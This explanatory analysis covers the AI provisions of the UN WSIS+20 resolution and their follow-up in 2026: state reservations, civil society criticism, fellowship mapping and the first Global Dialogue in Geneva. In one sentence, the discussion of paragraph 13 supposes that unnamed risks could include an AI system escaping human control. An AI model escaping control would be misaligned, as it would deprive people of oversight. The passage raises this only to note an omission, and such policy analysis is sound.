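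States were more specific in resolution 78/213, in which the Assembly warned that AI without proper safeguards could reinforce racial and gender discrimination, and that algorithms can discriminate when their training data are inaccurate or unrepresentative. Paragraph 70 of the WSIS+20 text recalls that resolution, but readers have to follow the reference to find the warning, and few besides determined lawyers or officials will.

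When a violation is easy to recognise, as with unlawful surveillance, general wording therefore protects people about as well as AI-specific wording would. It protects them less well against biased or unexplained decisions, where much depends on knowing what to check. The fellowship for officials could have taught this, but states didn't include human rights among its subjects in paragraph 86. Resolution 79/325 puts human rights, transparency and human oversight on the agenda of the Global Dialogue, which can only discuss them.

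### What is missing

The adopted resolution sets no limits on particular uses of AI. The General Assembly had set limits, in general terms, in resolution 78/265 of March 2024, which the United States led and more than 120 countries backed. According to IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, the Assembly called on everyone to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. The November recommendations cited that passage and called for explicit wording on prohibition. The adopted text has no such wording and doesn't recall resolution 78/265, though the earlier call still stands.

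The WSIS+20 outcome document also places no specific duties on AI developers. Paragraph 71 applies to them as it does to any technology company, but only as an appeal. The document contains no request that developers test models before release, report serious incidents or disclose their training data. Paragraph 85 encourages open training data and paragraph 49 supports the protection of intellectual property, but the document gives no way to reconcile the two when the data include copyrighted work.

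The resolution also doesn't mention military AI. The Assembly had restricted the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters in August. States didn't raise the subject in December, and they deal with it in the Assembly's disarmament work. The United Nations reported that at the same annual session, a draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against it.

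The resolution covers the most capable AI models only in the general language of paragraph 13, where states recognize "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". These risks could include an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon, but states mention neither. They also don't say how capable a model must be to need special precautions, or who should decide. The Scientific Panel can examine these risks in its annual report, but its mandate doesn't allow it to tell governments what to do about them.

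## How the text was judged and what followed in 2026

No state called for a vote on 17 December 2025, but many delegations recorded reservations around the adoption. Most had little to do with AI. Speakers objected to wording on sanctions, gender and territories under foreign occupation. India, Israel, Iran and the G77 and China also complained that the last stage of the talks lacked transparency. That complaint is relevant to AI because the co-facilitators rewrote three of the four AI paragraphs in the final week.

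### Governments on the AI provisions

The United States went furthest in its objections. According to Digital Watch's transcript, its representative opposed the references to the Global Digital Compact and the Scientific Panel, and gave the fellowship and research programmes as examples of "more bureaucracy". The United States dissociated itself from all wording contrary to its stated positions, which affects paragraphs 84, 86 and 87. Its representative didn't object to the Global Dialogue by name, or to the partnerships on open models and compute in paragraph 85.

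The United States objected even though the text by then only "noted" the Compact and the Panel, so an even weaker verb would probably not have changed its position. Its dissociation doesn't cancel the task in paragraph 86, which belongs to UN agencies, but it does make US funding for the fellowship unlikely.

India, by contrast, thought the fellowship and research programmes could be a "game-changer" for the Global South. But its representative described the commitments on financing, technology transfer and capacity-building as largely procedural and deferred to later assessments. That description fits the AI section, in which states promise no new money.

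Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, made only one complaint specifically about AI. The group had asked for reporting on how automation and AI affect employment, but the final text doesn't include it. In paragraph 34, states say they are determined that AI should complement human labour, but they don't ask anyone to check whether it does.

The group also regretted that the text omits "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental diplomacy under which all states share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. The complaint was about the whole document, but the principle would have given developing countries a better argument for asking richer states to pay for compute.

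Several other reservations affect AI without mentioning it. The protections for people affected by AI are in the general human rights paragraphs, and Iran dissociated itself from that whole section, arguing that WSIS was never meant to have a human rights pillar. Russia said it wouldn't consider itself bound by paragraphs 77, 78 and 119. In paragraph 78, states promise to cooperate against disinformation. The United States and Argentina also objected to language on disinformation, while the G77 and China complained that the text lacked a clear approach to the problem. A government that cites the resolution against AI-generated propaganda will therefore be relying on wording that several important states have objected to.

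Supporters mostly talked about how the text fits with other agreements. At the opening session on 16 December, the European Union stressed that WSIS+20 and the Compact complement each other, according to Digital Watch's (2025) summary. Saudi Arabia's minister argued there that people without access to AI also lose access to jobs, digital education and prosperity. Brazil called the result a compromise that might not be ideal for many delegations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025).

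Bangladesh raised the separate problem of timing. Its representative expected many changes in the next 24 to 36 months and thought the next review, scheduled for 2035, might be about entirely different questions.

### Civil society and business

The day after the adoption, Global Partners Digital (2025) concluded that the AI provisions largely reaffirmed existing processes. "Reaffirmed" is too strong a word for paragraph 84, but the general conclusion is sound, since states created no new institution in the AI section.

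IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on digital justice, addressed the General Assembly shortly before it adopted the outcome document. Its representative described a worker in India who folds hand towels hundreds of times a day while wearing a head-mounted camera to produce AI training data. The document's AI section contains no provisions for such workers. States encourage open training data in paragraph 85 but do not mention the people who produce it. Paragraph 34 is about workers whom AI might replace.

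The organisation wanted levies on technology companies to pay for digital infrastructure, an international "AI constitution" based on global democracy, and a global mechanism to assess new technologies. Its representative, who like every speaker had three minutes, didn't explain what the constitution would contain. States would have had to negotiate a treaty to make it binding. The assessment mechanism is closer to an existing body, the Scientific Panel, which assesses AI but not other technologies.

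Another criticism is that states failed to adopt a precautionary approach, which Bot Populi's *The road from WSIS to WSIS+20* lists first among the major omissions. Under such an approach, governments would restrict a risky technology before anyone had proved that it causes harm. The criticism is accurate, because in paragraph 13 states recognize the need to identify and reduce risks but leave each government free to wait for more evidence. However, precaution could also slow the spread of AI to countries that want it sooner, and most of developing countries' requests in the negotiations were about access.

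The Africa ICT Alliance, a business-led group with members in more than 40 countries, was happier with the outcome. Its chair praised the decision to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent and suggested using the Forum to review WSIS and the Compact together. He mentioned AI only in passing, as one reason for countries to cooperate.

David Souter, who advised on the development of the resolution, wrote about it almost a year later in his APC column. He calls it "largely rhetorical and aspirational" and adds that this isn't a criticism, because it was what was feasible. His role gives him some reason to be lenient, but he is also frank about the limits of keeping a twenty-year-old framework when the technology has changed so much. His description fits paragraphs 84, 85 and 87 well, but it fits paragraph 86 less well because one can check whether the agencies did what states asked there.

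### The mapping and the fellowship

The agencies had done part of the mapping before states asked for it. On 15 December 2025, two days before the adoption, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI launched an online UN AI Resource Hub with more than 750 initiatives from over 50 UN entities, according to ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub*. Many of these are projects in which agencies use AI themselves, for instance to monitor mining sites from satellite images, so the hub covers much more than training.

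ITU later published a page on training and other capacity-building, which it presents as a response to paragraph 86. Some entries had application deadlines in July 2026, so the page was probably online around the time of the Dialogue.

So a map exists, but it's rough. One entry is a project for Mongolian law enforcement whose workshops ended in June 2024. Another is a youth leadership programme on intercultural dialogue, with AI as the theme of its 2026 edition. A bigger weakness is that the page only lists what agencies offer. States had also asked the group to identify gaps, which a government reading the page would have to work out for itself.

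It's less clear what happened to the fellowship. The page includes four programmes that resemble one:

| Programme | Participants | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Women in AI Fellowship, run by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) | Women diplomats | AI in international peace and security |
| Artificial Intelligence for the Public Sector Fellowship | Public sector professionals | Assessing AI systems and planning AI-based public services, with course fees paid |
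| Data Science Fellowship, run by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) | Young data scientists | Mentoring and work on development projects |
| AI Ethics Action Cohorts, run by UNESCO | Public officials in Africa and small island states | Six months of support in assessing AI's ethical impact and a country's readiness for AI |

ITU doesn't identify any of them as the fellowship that states called for. The public sector fellowship is the closest match, because it is for public servants and comes with funding. But its entry doesn't give a start date or number of places, or mention the resolution. If agencies set it up after December 2025, they have arguably met the request in paragraph 86, but if it is older, they have only listed an existing programme.

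The fellowship in the Zero Draft was meant to help officials take part in international AI governance. Of the four programmes, only UNIDIR's has that stated aim, but it is open only to women diplomats and covers only security questions, which the WSIS text leaves out. A male trade or telecoms official who has to negotiate on civilian AI in 2027 therefore has no obvious programme to apply to.

Some of the listed training does cover human rights, a subject that states left out of paragraph 86. UNESCO teaches judges and prosecutors to deal with bias, transparency and privacy when courts use algorithms. The list also includes a course in which police officers practise using facial recognition, the kind of technology that the surveillance safeguard in paragraph 74 is meant to restrain.

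The closest equivalent to the research programmes is a coalition on AI and equity convened by the UN's social development research institute. Its members plan joint research and policy briefs before the 2027 Dialogue but haven't yet settled on specific commitments.

The states that worried about duplication can find support in all this. UNESCO's Director-General told a session on AI divides at the Dialogue that over the last few years his organisation had provided training programmes and tools for more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial workers (United Nations, *Bridging AI divides*). But that total does not show how much the participants learned, or whether officials from the poorest countries got a fair share of the places.

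Paragraph 86 also asked the group to report to the Dialogue in July 2026, but no such report appears to be public. UNDP's Robert Opp and a colleague from the UN's disaster risk office hosted the session on AI divides as co-leads from the Working Group. They didn't mention the mapping or the fellowship in their opening remarks. The group may well have met the deadline, since it could have reported later in that session, in another one, or in a document for delegates.

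### The Panel's first report and the Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The representatives of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it.

The Scientific Panel presented its first report on the opening day. Its 40 experts had completed it in three months (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026), and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls it preliminary. That is a short time to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of a technology that changes this quickly. Experts and leaders at the meeting emphasised how fast AI was accelerating (Karim, *Global AI Governance Cannot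 Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026). The Panel's next annual report will inform the 2027 Dialogue.

The sessions showed some of what paragraph 85 would involve in practice. El Salvador's vice-president said his government had given students more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets. It uses Google Classroom in public schools and has an agreement with Elon Musk for free AI tutoring. In mountain areas with poor connections, some pupils played solitaire on the new laptops instead.

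Earlier in the same session, the co-host from the UN's disaster risk office had warned countries against depending on technologies they can't examine, adapt or govern. El Salvador got AI into schools quickly by relying on two American companies. The open models in paragraph 85 could reduce that kind of dependence, but only for a government with the staff and compute to run them.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries as having to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A government that follows paragraph 85's encouragement of open models may therefore end up using a Chinese one. Chatham House sees some promise in a summit proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing governance initiatives and help countries develop shared safety baselines. But it doesn't expect this to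 counter US and Chinese dominance.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in compute, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop and govern AI.
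- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the AI life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first two points are close to paragraph 85. The third has no counterpart in the WSIS+20 AI section. But the summary carries less political weight than the resolution, because states negotiated and adopted the resolution themselves.

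Several civil society coalitions saw the meeting as an important step towards a global forum but reported unequal participation, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance*. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds that the Dialogue's main difficulty is its format. The UN can bring every country into the discussion on formally equal terms, which gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept.

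That difficulty will be greater at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where the co-chairs have to work towards common understandings among governments. The President of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs, who are from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, in October 2026. The review of the Compact should follow at the Assembly session that opens in 2027, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

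### Road maps and ITU

Much of the remaining follow-up depends on road maps, which the Internet Society's Carl Gahnberg still described as future work in April 2026. In *From Commitments to Practice* (2026), he argues that road maps, measurement and institutional reforms will determine whether the WSIS+20 commitments are put into practice.

For AI, the most useful of these would be the joint road map for WSIS and the Compact. It could give each of the Compact's AI commitments a responsible agency and a date, and supply the indicators that the AI section lacks. It is unclear whether a joint road map now exists.

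At ITU, the 2026 follow-up was mostly administrative. The secretariat gave the ITU Council a list of the items in the resolution that involve ITU, and according to a Council paper, the cost falls within the budget already allocated for 2025 and 2026. Russia had proposed revising the Council's resolution on ITU's role in WSIS. In January 2026 a Council working group postponed discussion of the proposal until the secretariat had presented an analysis of gaps, according to a later ITU document.
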